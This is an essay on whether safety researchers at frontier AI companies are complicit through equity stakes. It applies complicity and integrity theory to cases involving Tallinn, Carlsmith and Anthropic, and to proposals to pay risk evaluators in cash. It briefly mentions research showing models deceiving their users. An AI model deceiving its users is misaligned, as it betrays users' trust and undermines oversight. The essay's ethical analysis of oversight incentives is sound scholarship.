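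John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought that Kutz had given up on causation too quickly. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that accomplices always make a difference, and do so through the principal. On this view, someone who pays a hitman causes the victim's death, but only the hitman is the killer. The view is harder to defend when the principal could have managed without the help. Gardner discusses such cases using the example of an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would.

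The dealer adds his own sales and prevents a competitor's. Gardner denies that the two cancel out, because the dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way he doesn't for anyone else's. He could cite the competitor's sales as a justification only if he had entered the trade to prevent them, and he plainly hadn't. A researcher might likewise say that the developer would otherwise have hired someone less careful. By Gardner's test, this helps her only if keeping that person out was one of her reasons for taking the job.

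Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies with cases in which the help may have made no difference. In the 1890s an Alabama judge named Tally learned that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man named Ross, and he telegraphed an operator not to deliver a message warning Ross. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved Ross, but the court considered it enough that Tally had deprived him of a single chance of survival. In Kutz's view, Tally's telegram was therefore a potential cause of the death, and a potential cause is enough for complicity even if nobody can show that it was an actual one.

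Kutz wrote the paper with government lawyers in mind. After 2001, US Justice Department lawyers wrote memos that gave legal cover for the abusive interrogation of prisoners. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memos, so it is hard to call the lawyers its cause, but Kutz considers them morally tainted by it. Safety staff could be in a similar position if a developer has already decided to release a model and wants a report to justify the decision.

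### Lepora and Goodin's graded account

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2017), a short summary of their account, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is causal or potentially causal. By this definition, Judge Tally was complicit whether or not his telegram made a difference. The definition excludes full partners in the wrong, who are more than accomplices, and people whose acts could not have affected it.

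The book they were summarising, Lepora and Goodin (2013), *On Complicity and Compromise*, makes blame depend on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to their framework, writes the relationship out as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

| Factor | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Badness | How bad the principal wrong is, which can differ from how blameworthy the principal is |
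| Responsibility | Whether the helper acted voluntarily, and knew or should have known both that the act could contribute and that the thing it contributed to was wrong |
| Contribution | How central, close to the wrong and reversible the help was, when it came, and whether the helper made the plan or adapted to it |
| Shared purpose | How far the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strong they are, and whether the helper acts on them |

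Both halves of the formula include responsibility, so a person with none bears no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame, because the teller did not act voluntarily. In the book, too, a person who fails any one of the conditions for responsibility bears no blame. A helper who shares none of the wrongdoer's aims can still be to blame under the first half, because Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing is enough.

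The contribution factor has the most parts, one of which is centrality. Lepora and Goodin measure centrality by listing the ways the wrong could happen and working out what share of them need the helper. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a developer will release a dangerous model. This includes a 10% chance that the release depends on one researcher's approval and a 30% chance that a colleague approves it or managers go ahead anyway. The centrality of her approval is 10/40, or 0.25. Lepora and Goodin base this figure on what people could have expected when they acted, so it doesn't fall to zero if the managers turn out not to need her.

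Proximity depends on how many later choices and chance events separate the act from the wrong. Approving a release is closer to the wrong than inventing a test two years earlier. An act counts for more if nobody can reverse it, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Timing matters because people can also help after the wrong is done. For example, praising one reckless release may encourage the next.

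The last two parts are a person's role in making the plan and their responsiveness to it. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit, but only the first shaped the plan. Responsiveness is how far someone actively adjusts to make the plan succeed, rather than doing exactly what it requires.

The formula is flawed as written because it multiplies contribution by the badness of the wrong but doesn't do the same for shared purpose. Eagerly sharing a shoplifter's aims would then add as much blame as eagerly sharing a war criminal's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad those aims are. The exact numbers are not very reliable, but the list of factors is still a good guide to what to ask.

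The resulting judgment is also only provisional. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, stress that an accomplice is always blameworthy "pro tanto", meaning as far as the contribution goes. Other considerations may outweigh this blame. Someone who objects to a harmful practice, or reduces their own part in it, may have something to explain without being to blame overall.

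### Four people and one release

Suppose a developer does something seriously wrong by releasing a model despite strong evidence that it is dangerous. The table compares a safety researcher who worked on the release and owns shares, the same researcher with only a salary, an outside evaluator whom the developer paid to test the model, and someone who owns a little of the company through an index fund. The scores are invented and range from 0 to 1, with badness set at 1 in every case.

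| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher with equity | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Researcher on salary | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Paid outside evaluator | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Index-fund holder | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The two researchers do the same work, so they contribute nearly the same amount, though the one who accepts shares in place of cash saves the company some money. Equity mainly affects shared purpose, since the company and the shareholder both want the release to be profitable. But Lepora and Goodin ask whether a person acts on a shared aim, and a person can have one without acting on it. If the shares didn't affect what the researcher did, her score for shared purpose should be 0 and her blame 0.27, the same as on salary. She may be unable to tell whether they did, because people are poor judges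 of how money affects them.

Equity can also increase a researcher's responsibility for staying at a company, because it can make resigning easier. A researcher with $10 million in shares that she can sell is able to resign without hardship, so her decision to stay is more voluntary than that of a colleague who needs each month's salary. Unvested shares make leaving more expensive, but giving up a windfall is not much like being coerced.

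The evaluator scores lower than either researcher because she has no part in planning the release, and the developer could probably have gone ahead without her. If a law or a customer required an outside report before release, her contribution might rise to 0.6 and her blame to 0.54, above that of the researcher with equity. The fee hardly affects the result, because an unpaid evaluator who wrote the same report would make the same contribution.

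In *Stakeholder Duties*, Sandbu (2012) asks whether owning part of a business is worse than lending to it. He imagines a burglar who has just left prison and needs money for tools. One backer lends it at interest, and another provides it in return for the loot. Most people would think both backers carry some responsibility. Sandbu concludes that shareholders are generally complicit in what a company does and lenders generally aren't, because shareholders delegate to the company the authority to act on their behalf.

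A salary, like a loan, pays a fixed sum regardless of profits. On Sandbu's view, then, a salaried researcher is responsible for her work, and holding shares makes her responsible as an owner too. This is the clearest reason to think that equity adds to complicity even if it never influences a decision.

The same reasoning could make the index-fund holder complicit, despite a score close to zero. Kutz (2000), in *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, likewise applies his principle to shareholders' liability for harms that their companies cause. Magdalena Smith thinks that Kutz misapplies his own theory. She argues that ordinary shareholders intentionally take part in the stock market rather than in the companies whose shares they hold, so they aren't responsible for what any one company does. Her argument is convincing for index-fund investors, who never chose the company and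 may not know that they own shares in it. Sandbu himself sets aside investors who hold shares through funds or know little about what they own. The argument is much weaker for employees, who chose the company and work for it.

### Whether it is wrong to benefit from a wrong

Magdalena Smith thinks that shareholders are accountable for any gains from wrongdoing. Gardner mentions a similar case, in which foreign companies profit from cheaply using roads and ports that a country built with slave labour. Arguably the companies make the original wrong worse, although they had no part in causing it.

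In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people who gain from an injustice can owe its victims compensation even if they did nothing wrong and never sought the gain. He reasons that someone who sincerely condemns the injustice should not be content to keep its proceeds while the victims go without. On this view, a person who gained innocently can still be at fault for refusing to compensate the victims.

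Christian Barry and David Wiens think this applies to too many people, since almost everyone gains something from past wrongs. In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), they argue that innocent beneficiaries owe victims a special duty only if receiving or keeping the benefit helps sustain the harm. Someone who keeps a stolen bicycle sustains the owner's loss, but someone whose house gains value because a distant wrongful war raised demand for housing doesn't sustain anyone's injury by staying in it.

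By Barry and Wiens's test, most holders of AI shares would owe little merely for having gained. Selling a share passes it to someone else and does nothing for anyone the company may have harmed. An employee whose unvested equity keeps her working on a harmful project is different, but her contribution is already grounds for complaint. Sandbu also rejects benefit as a basis for investors' responsibility. One difficulty with that basis is that a share's market price already includes the profits buyers expect. Someone who bought Anthropic stock at $83 paid for those expectations, whereas an employee with an option at $2.91 received nearly all of the rise. If gains matter morally, early employees bear far more responsibility than later buyers.

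A duty to compensate victims also fits AI risk badly. If the wrong is exposing people to a possible catastrophe, there may be no victims yet, and after a catastrophe it could be too late to compensate them. The nearest equivalent would be to spend the gains on making a catastrophe less likely.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, worries that advanced AI could destroy humanity and gives large sums to efforts to prevent that. He also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, and describes his general policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

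Tallinn gives three reasons for investing in AI companies. Well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest rarely stops them. He gives away more when he is richer. And his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are worth most. Suppose $10 million of AI shares would become $100 million if progress is fast and $5 million if it stalls, while the same amount in other investments would become $20 million either way. If progress is fast, which is the more dangerous case, the AI investor would have five times as much to give away.

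This hedge works only if the money arrives in time. Tallinn acknowledges that his policy works less well if AI becomes dangerous very soon, because shares in unlisted companies are hard to sell. Anthropic's listing makes selling easier, though the lock-ups delay many sales.

Tallinn's investment was a more direct contribution than most shareholdings. Sandbu argues that investors usually don't enable what companies do, because each is one of many and most buy their shares from other investors. Neither reason applies to a large investor in a company's first funding round, whose money goes straight to the company. But Tallinn believes that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thinks its founders didn't want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy, and he acknowledges that having investors known for caring about safety may have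 helped with recruitment.

If other investors would have replaced Tallinn, his contribution was less central, but that does not justify it under Gardner's test, because keeping them out does not seem to have been his main aim. His other two reasons do not depend on whether he would have been replaced, and they could justify the investment if his donations do more good than the investment did harm. Tallinn is unsure whether the safety work he has supported at AI companies outweighs the extra competition those companies created.

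Critics add that concerned investors should consider what happens when many of them follow the same policy. If people worried about AI had collectively refused to support another developer, Anthropic might have lost much of the goodwill it drew on. Tallinn accepts this criticism as fair.

An investment can also signal endorsement. Engineers deciding whether to join a company may be reassured that someone who fears AI has put money into it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans. He also didn't want a stake to bias what he thought and said in the company's favour. Tallinn says the signal gave him pause too, but he still doesn't think the world would clearly be better if he had declined.

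Investors may also find it socially harder to criticise a company they have funded. One critic proposed that Tallinn publish his specific concerns about a company before investing in it. This would weaken the endorsement, help potential recruits know what to watch for, and make later criticism less awkward, although the company would still receive the money.

The policy is easiest to defend for shares bought on a stock exchange, because they offer the same kind of hedge, the money goes to another investor, and nobody treats the purchase as an endorsement. It is hardest to defend for a new company's first funding round, where returns can be largest but the investor also contributes most to the company.

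### The argument premise by premise

The case against holding a stake in a frontier developer can be put as a short argument:

1. Frontier AI development, as companies now pursue it, is a serious wrong.
2. The holder of a stake knowingly contributes to it or benefits from it.
3. The holder has no sufficient justification.
4. Therefore, the holder is to blame for being complicit in it.

People who accept the first premise usually argue that developers expose everyone to a risk of disaster without their consent, partly for profit. The best objection is that imposing risks on others is not always wrong. Societies allow air travel and chemical plants because the benefits are large and the risks tolerable. Whether the risk from AI is tolerable depends on how much good the technology will do and on risk estimates that experts dispute and cannot check. A developer that is more careful than its rivals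 might also reduce the total risk, if those rivals would build the same systems anyway. The theory of complicity cannot settle whether the premise is true.

Releasing a model after concealing a failed safety test is wrong even if frontier development in general is not. This narrower premise is easier to defend, and it implicates fewer people, mainly those who helped with the release or the concealment.

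Uncertainty about the first premise doesn't remove the problem either. Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the person could and should have known at the time. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her company is doing something terrible can't reasonably treat that chance as zero. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, explains that Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low threshold for complicity so that people recognise they have "a case to answer" before they are too committed to change course.

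Safety staff can answer the second premise by saying that they work to prevent the harm. This is a strong reply when it is true, but the same work may also help a company sell a dangerous product. Stanbury and colleagues discuss a similar problem in fertility clinics that promote expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. They argue that a doctor who provides the treatments is complicit, because the clinic can't sell most of them without doctors. A doctor who avoids the treatments but says nothing about colleagues who use them only acquiesces, which still creates some responsibility to act. A researcher who must approve a release is more like the doctor who provides the treatments, while one who studies how models work, and whose results no release depends on, is more like the doctor who says nothing.

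The other half of the premise, about benefiting, adds little to the case for complicity. An index-fund holder who gains from a wrong without contributing to it may have a reason to give the money away, but that falls far short of being complicit.

The third premise fails if the contribution does enough good. Oskar Schindler contributed to the German war effort and saved many Jews by doing so. Lepora and Goodin hold that being complicit may sometimes be "the best thing to do in a bad situation". Safety researchers often make a version of this argument when they say they can do more good inside a company than outside it.

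Even if that argument succeeds, it justifies the job but not necessarily the shares. A researcher who could do the same work for a salary alone, or give her shares away, needs a separate reason to keep them. Wanting the money may be reason enough if the company is doing nothing wrong, but it is a poor reason to own part of a company she believes is endangering everyone. Planning to donate the proceeds is a better reason, though the doubts about Tallinn's policy apply here too.

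### Culpable ignorance

A researcher may join a developer for good reasons and stay after those reasons no longer hold. Suppose she accepts shares in January, when the evidence suggests that the company's models are safe. By June the evidence suggests otherwise, but she interprets it generously because concluding that the models are unsafe would cost her $10 million. She keeps helping with releases and sincerely believes that they are safe. Her conflict of interest has led her to keep contributing when she would otherwise have stopped.

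Her sincerity seems to excuse her, since she doesn't know she is doing anything wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires such knowledge, a debate described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. Much of the debate concerns people who are to blame for their own ignorance. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know of the danger, but should have read the recent medical journal that described it.

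Smith separates two acts. Failing to read the journal is the "benighting act", which leaves the doctor ignorant. Giving the oxygen is the unwitting wrongful act, done because of that ignorance. Some philosophers blame the doctor only for the first act, while others also assign at least some blame for the second.

Accepting the shares could be the researcher's benighting act, because it made her likely to misread what she saw even though she did not skip any reading. Whether this was culpable depends on whether she could have foreseen the effect and avoided it without unreasonable sacrifice. Research on motivated reasoning makes the effect easy to foresee for anyone who judges evidence about AI for a living. Avoiding it is harder if the company offered no other form of pay, or if refusing the shares would have meant giving up valuable work.

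One objection is that friendships, prestige and a regular salary also distort judgment, so this argument would make nearly every employee culpable for any mistake that favours the company. But some of these pressures are easier to avoid than others. An employee can hardly avoid having colleagues, but she may be able to sell her shares. She can also ask someone without a stake to review her reading of the evidence, and agree in advance to take that person's view seriously. A researcher who keeps her shares but arranges such a review has done much of what anyone could ask of her.

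If the person holding the stake arranges no check, how much she is to blame depends on which view of Smith's two acts is right. If she is to blame only for the benighting act, her fault is fixed in January, whether the models later prove harmless or disastrous. If she is also to blame for what she does in ignorance, her fault grows with every release she supports after June. Lepora and Goodin's formula fits the second view, because it treats what a person should have known as if she had known it. On that reading, a distorted belief does not excuse her from complicity if she could have prevented the distortion.

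## Integrity and the case for working inside a company

Integrity means acting on one's considered commitments, including under pressure. A safety researcher can read and report every test result accurately and still lack it. Suppose she privately thinks her company should slow down, but tells colleagues that its pace is fine and stays for the shares. She has abandoned something she believed, and the people around her no longer know what she thinks.

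### Two accounts of integrity

The English philosopher Bernard Williams connected integrity to a person's identity. Most people have a few projects or convictions they take so seriously that these are, in his phrase, "what his life is about". Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so it can require people to give up even these commitments when doing so would produce a better outcome. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) called this demand an attack on people's integrity because it separates them from the convictions that make their actions their own.

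The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes one objection to this account, that people can be loyal to commitments that rest on ignorance or self-deception. Someone with a large stake is especially prone to this, since the money may gradually change what she thinks her convictions are.

In 1995 the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun proposed that integrity is mainly a social virtue. On her account, people are trying to work out together what is worth doing, and a person with integrity treats her own best judgment as something that should matter to the others. Lying about her views, hiding them, or "selling them out for rewards or to avoid penalties" would normally show that she lacks integrity. Calhoun allows exceptions, and a duty to keep a test result confidential could presumably be one. Calhoun also expects a person with integrity to respect other people's judgment, which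 excludes fanatics.

In a review of Calhoun's paper, Weithman (1995) objects that standing by a false judgment does not display integrity, however sincere the person is. On this view, integrity would be nearly impossible to recognise in disputes about AI risk, where nobody can yet check who is right. The more common view is that people can be wrong and still have integrity.

Integrity is different from having clean hands, which means staying out of wrongdoing. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI developer and never tells anyone why has clean hands, but she has withheld a judgment that others could have used. Someone who takes the job may have integrity even if the company does wrong, as long as she is open about her reasons and continues to act on them.

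### George and the weapons laboratory

In Williams's best-known example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find work, so his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. He is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

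A utilitarian would think George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong for George, because it treats his opposition to the weapons as one more preference to weigh against the others, and makes what he should do with his life depend on the rival's plans.

Williams doesn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious. Many safety researchers would say their own situation is closer to Jim's, because they believe everyone's life may be at stake. But Jim knows whom he would save, while a researcher who joins a developer can only guess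 how much safer her work will make anyone.

Whether joining a company conflicts with a researcher's integrity also depends on her commitments. If she has resolved never to help build dangerous AI, she is in George's position. If she is committed to making AI less dangerous by whatever honest means work best, taking the job may be a way to act on that commitment. Most safety staff would presumably describe themselves in the second way. That description also permits the better-paid choice, so they have reason to examine it carefully.

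Three changes to the example bring it closer to an AI company.

Suppose George's laboratory is a private company and pays him with 10,000 shares worth $50 each. If he slows the research enough to lower the share price by a fifth, he loses $100,000. The case for taking the job was that he would be less zealous than his rival, but the shares give him a reason to be just as zealous. He might still slow the work, so the shares do not refute that case, but they make him less likely to do it. They also give other people less reason to believe him when he says why he works there.

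*George can slow the work.* He might do as little as possible without getting fired. This strengthens the utilitarian argument, but he would have to deceive his colleagues every day, which is a clear failure of integrity on Calhoun's account. He could avoid the deception by arguing openly for delay, as long as his employer tolerated it.

*George is the safety inspector.* His job is to prevent leaks, and his rival for the post would be careless. Taking the job is easiest to defend in this version, because the work itself prevents harm and George would do it better. But having a respected inspector may also help the laboratory get permits and reassure its neighbours. If the managers can overrule him whenever they like, he may mainly be helping the research to continue.

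### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The older chemist tells George that he is replaceable. Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in a 1975 paper, which a Polish journal later published in translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). Because Glover judges actions by their consequences, he would see nothing wrong in taking the job if it made no difference. But he thinks people who use this argument usually overlook some of the effects of their actions.

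A conscientious scientist who turns down a weapons job is free to do something useful instead. That work might not get done otherwise, because the other applicants for the job probably don't choose projects for their social value. A scientist whom colleagues respect also makes the research more respectable by joining it, and does a little to discredit it by refusing on principle. Someone who refuses can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers the scientist who takes the job and deliberately works slowly, and warns that constant deception is hard to confine to one part of a life.

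Replaceability also reduces the good that a safety researcher can claim to do. A researcher who says that someone else would have done the harm in her place can't consistently take credit for all of the good. Suppose a developer's next model has ten serious faults, of which she would find eight and the person who would otherwise get the job would find six. By taking the job, she adds two. She would do more good at a nonprofit if, in the same time, she could build tests that nobody else would build and that would find three serious faults in other companies' models.

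The argument can also fail because refusals add up. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem that many people's acts can together have bad results even though no single act seems to make a difference. Glover gives the example of a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans to eat. If every bandit takes one bean from each plate, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if a hundred researchers could delay a dangerous model a hundred days by refusing to work on it, each refusal would account for one day of the delay.

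Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, explains the limits of this principle with the example of an election. A vote directly affects who wins only if it decides the result. Suppose a developer needs 20 safety researchers and 30 qualified people apply. The developer can still fill every post after ten refusals, but an eleventh leaves one empty. Someone who knows that only three others will refuse can't claim that their own refusal directly prevents anything.

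Her refusal may still influence others. Glover calls this a spiral, in which the number of people who do something changes how many others are willing to do it. Each respected researcher who joins a developer may make it easier for the next one to join, and each who refuses publicly may make it harder. Nobody knows how strong this effect is among AI researchers, but it is probably strongest for well-known people, who are also the hardest to replace.

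Glover is less sympathetic to people who refuse to take part in something in order to stay innocent. He discusses Solzhenitsyn's principle that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Glover admires people who live this way, but points out that others may suffer as a result. He also denies that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a moral feeling after thinking about it. These arguments are a good reply to anyone who refuses a job merely to feel innocent. They are weaker against Calhoun's kind of integrity, which partly benefits other people, who need to know what a well-informed person really thinks.

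### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that the technology the company is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He added that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

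His first reason for joining anyway was that he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, even though it helped speed up the race. A leading developer can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and support regulation. Carlsmith felt worse about the world when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he recognised that this comparison should include whatever the company's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

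His second reason was that his own effect could be good even if the company's was bad. As a first approximation, he wrote, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so someone who works for a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He cited Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, and said he also knew people doing good at institutions he trusted less. He acknowledged that a job with good effects could still be morally impermissible, but relied there mainly on his intuition that at least some of these people were acting rightly.

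These views are consistent, because a person can want a rule that binds everyone and still decide that obeying it alone would achieve little. But the position relies on replaceability twice, since the company's case for existing also depends on it. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else will build it anyway, an argument with the same form as the older chemist's to George. If every developer reasons this way, each gives the others a reason to hurry. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would go ahead even if Anthropic held back. This is plausible, but a company with a large stake in the race is poorly placed to judge how many would.

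Carlsmith also worried that joining Anthropic would signal more approval of the company than he felt, and he wrote the post partly to correct this. In it he criticised the company's past use of secret agreements that stopped former staff from disparaging it. But people can see from a staff list that a well-known writer on AI risk works there without ever reading his post.

His other worry was that the job would change his views. He had published many of them before joining, so he and everyone else can compare them with his later opinions. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, but declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, since those views might turn out to be right. This is reasonable, but if he did change his mind in the company's favour, it would be hard to tell whether he had learned something or adapted to his surroundings.

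### The case against safety work inside a developer

Critics of such jobs argue that safety work can speed up the development it is supposed to make safer. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is a safety goal, but customers also pay for it. A better test for dangerous behaviour may let a company release a model sooner. The objection is stronger against research that makes a model easier to sell than against research that shows the model deceiving its users. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have worried too much about this, though he sees arguments on both sides.

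A second charge is that safety staff lend the company credibility. Their presence may reassure legislators who are considering stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers who then work on making models more powerful. The staff could have this effect even if management ignored all their recommendations.

Defenders reply that even a researcher with little power can be useful. She can learn what the company is doing, talk to colleagues who would otherwise hear little about the risks, and be there if management becomes more willing to listen. She may also be able to report serious misconduct that no outsider would see. Critics answer that this last benefit exists only if insiders eventually speak up, and that they always have a reason to wait.

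Carlsmith also takes seriously the concern that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI. These employees may come to think alike, and their friends elsewhere may hesitate to criticise the company. He said he was mostly accepting this downside. No one has measured how much safety staff speed up AI development or improve a company's reputation, so neither side can show that the net effect supports its position.

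### The rift over Anthropic in 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He also said that researchers saw the hazards clearly and continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

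Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and whom Carlsmith had held up as an example, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system reliably pursue what people want. He added that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

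Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. But it was new for important staff who remained at the company to endorse the warning publicly, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The exchange also had effects outside the company. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days, and the heads of frontier developers called for a slowdown.

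Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about much of the danger but to disagree about what an individual should do about it. Both said publicly what they thought, so both meet Calhoun's standard on this occasion. Hubinger's statement also weakens the charge that he lends Anthropic false credibility, since nobody who read it could take his presence as a sign that the problem was under control. A critic could reply that his candour makes the company look even more trustworthy, and that he still works there.

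By November some of Anthropic's former allies had turned against it. The day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the publication of the "MisAnthropic Statement", which warned about the risks the company was taking. The Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The next day more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. They demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction.

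Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Fortune that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), drawing on interviews with former employees and others who knew the company, also reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision.

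Adler's remark is about his own acquaintances, and a petition can't show what most safety researchers think. Still, the break makes it harder to treat the number of safety researchers at Anthropic as a sign that the whole field approves of the company. It may also change who works there. If the people most worried about the company leave or never apply, those who remain will tend to be more comfortable with its decisions, even if none of them has changed their mind.

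### Signs that integrity has survived a stake

The philosopher Lynne McFall argued that people have integrity only if they are willing to bear the consequences of their convictions, and that integrity is possible only where it could be lost. A researcher whose employer has always done what she wanted has therefore not yet faced much of a test. The best evidence of her integrity comes from occasions when her convictions conflict with her financial interest as a shareholder.

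She can prepare for this by stating in advance when she would leave. Carlsmith said he would consider it a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wished, and that he hoped to admit his mistake and leave if he concluded that working there was wrong. These conditions are sincere but hard for others to apply, because they depend on his later judgment, which the job may affect. She could set a more precise condition, such as resigning if the company released a model that had failed one of its published safety tests. Outsiders could hold her to that only if they learned of the failure, and her promise would remain untested if the company never released such a model.

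Public dissent is easier to see, but how much it shows depends on what the person says. Anthropic's own prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee who only repeats that AI could be disastrous is hardly contradicting the company. Some people even see such warnings as advertising for the product's power. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan was more awkward for it, and an objection to a particular release would be even more so. Silence is harder to interpret, because a quiet employee may agree with the company, be bound by confidentiality, be busy, or be afraid of losing money.

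Safety staff may influence a company's decisions most by arguing internally for things that cost it money, such as delaying a profitable model. The Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post said he hardly noticed his equity influencing him when he did this. Another commenter suggested that owning shares could make such arguments more persuasive, because colleagues would know that the speaker stood to lose money too. Outsiders can't check either claim. They see whether the company released the model but seldom learn who objected, so they usually can't tell someone who argued hard for a delay and lost from someone who never raised the matter. A developer could record each safety employee's recommendation before a release and let an independent reviewer read it, though employees who knew about the reviewer might tailor their recommendations to that reader.

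## Whether safety staff should be paid in cash instead of equity

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a safety researcher's shares have influenced her advice, so some people think she should not have any. Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, proposed that AI companies pay the staff who judge risk in cash instead. His argument has four steps:

1. The people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release receive much of their pay in equity.
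2. That equity would probably lose value if their employer stopped building and releasing models.
3. They therefore risk losing huge sums if they sound the alarm.
4. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict of interest.

### What one ruling could cost

Suppose a safety researcher holds $44 million in vested shares, the estimated average for an Anthropic employee at the IPO price. She rules that a new model is too dangerous to release, and the news cuts the share price by 5%. If she can't sell beforehand and the price doesn't recover, the ruling costs her $2.2 million before tax, more than four years' pay at $500,000 a year. Most of her colleagues would lose much less. A colleague with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000.

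If she has pledged 80% of her shares to charity (the proportion Anthropic's cofounders have promised), the result depends on whether the company matches the pledge. The last column applies Anthropic's reported three-for-one match for longer-serving staff, on up to half of the holding.

| | No pledge | 80% pledged, no match | 80% pledged, with match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her own shares | $44 million | $8.8 million | $8.8 million |
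| The charity's shares | $0 | $35.2 million | $101.2 million |
| Her own loss | $2.2 million | $0.44 million | $0.44 million |
| The charity's loss | $0 | $1.76 million | $5.06 million |
| Total loss | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $5.5 million |

The pledge cuts her personal loss by four fifths, but her cause now depends on the company's share price. With the match, the ruling matters more to her than before if a dollar for the charity is worth more to her than about 35 cents for herself, which is probably true of someone who gives away 80% of her wealth.

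Scholl's second premise leaves out the harm an accident would do to shareholders. Suppose a serious accident would halve the share price. Blocking the release would certainly cost the researcher 5% of her holding, while allowing it would cost her 50% if an accident happened. Blocking it is better for her finances only if the chance of an accident is above 10%. If an accident would make the shares worthless, the threshold is still 5%. The public would bear most of the harm and get little of the profit, so it would presumably want her to block the release at a much lower risk. Equity therefore gives safety staff a reason to prevent disasters, but that reason is too weak when the risk is 1% or 2%.

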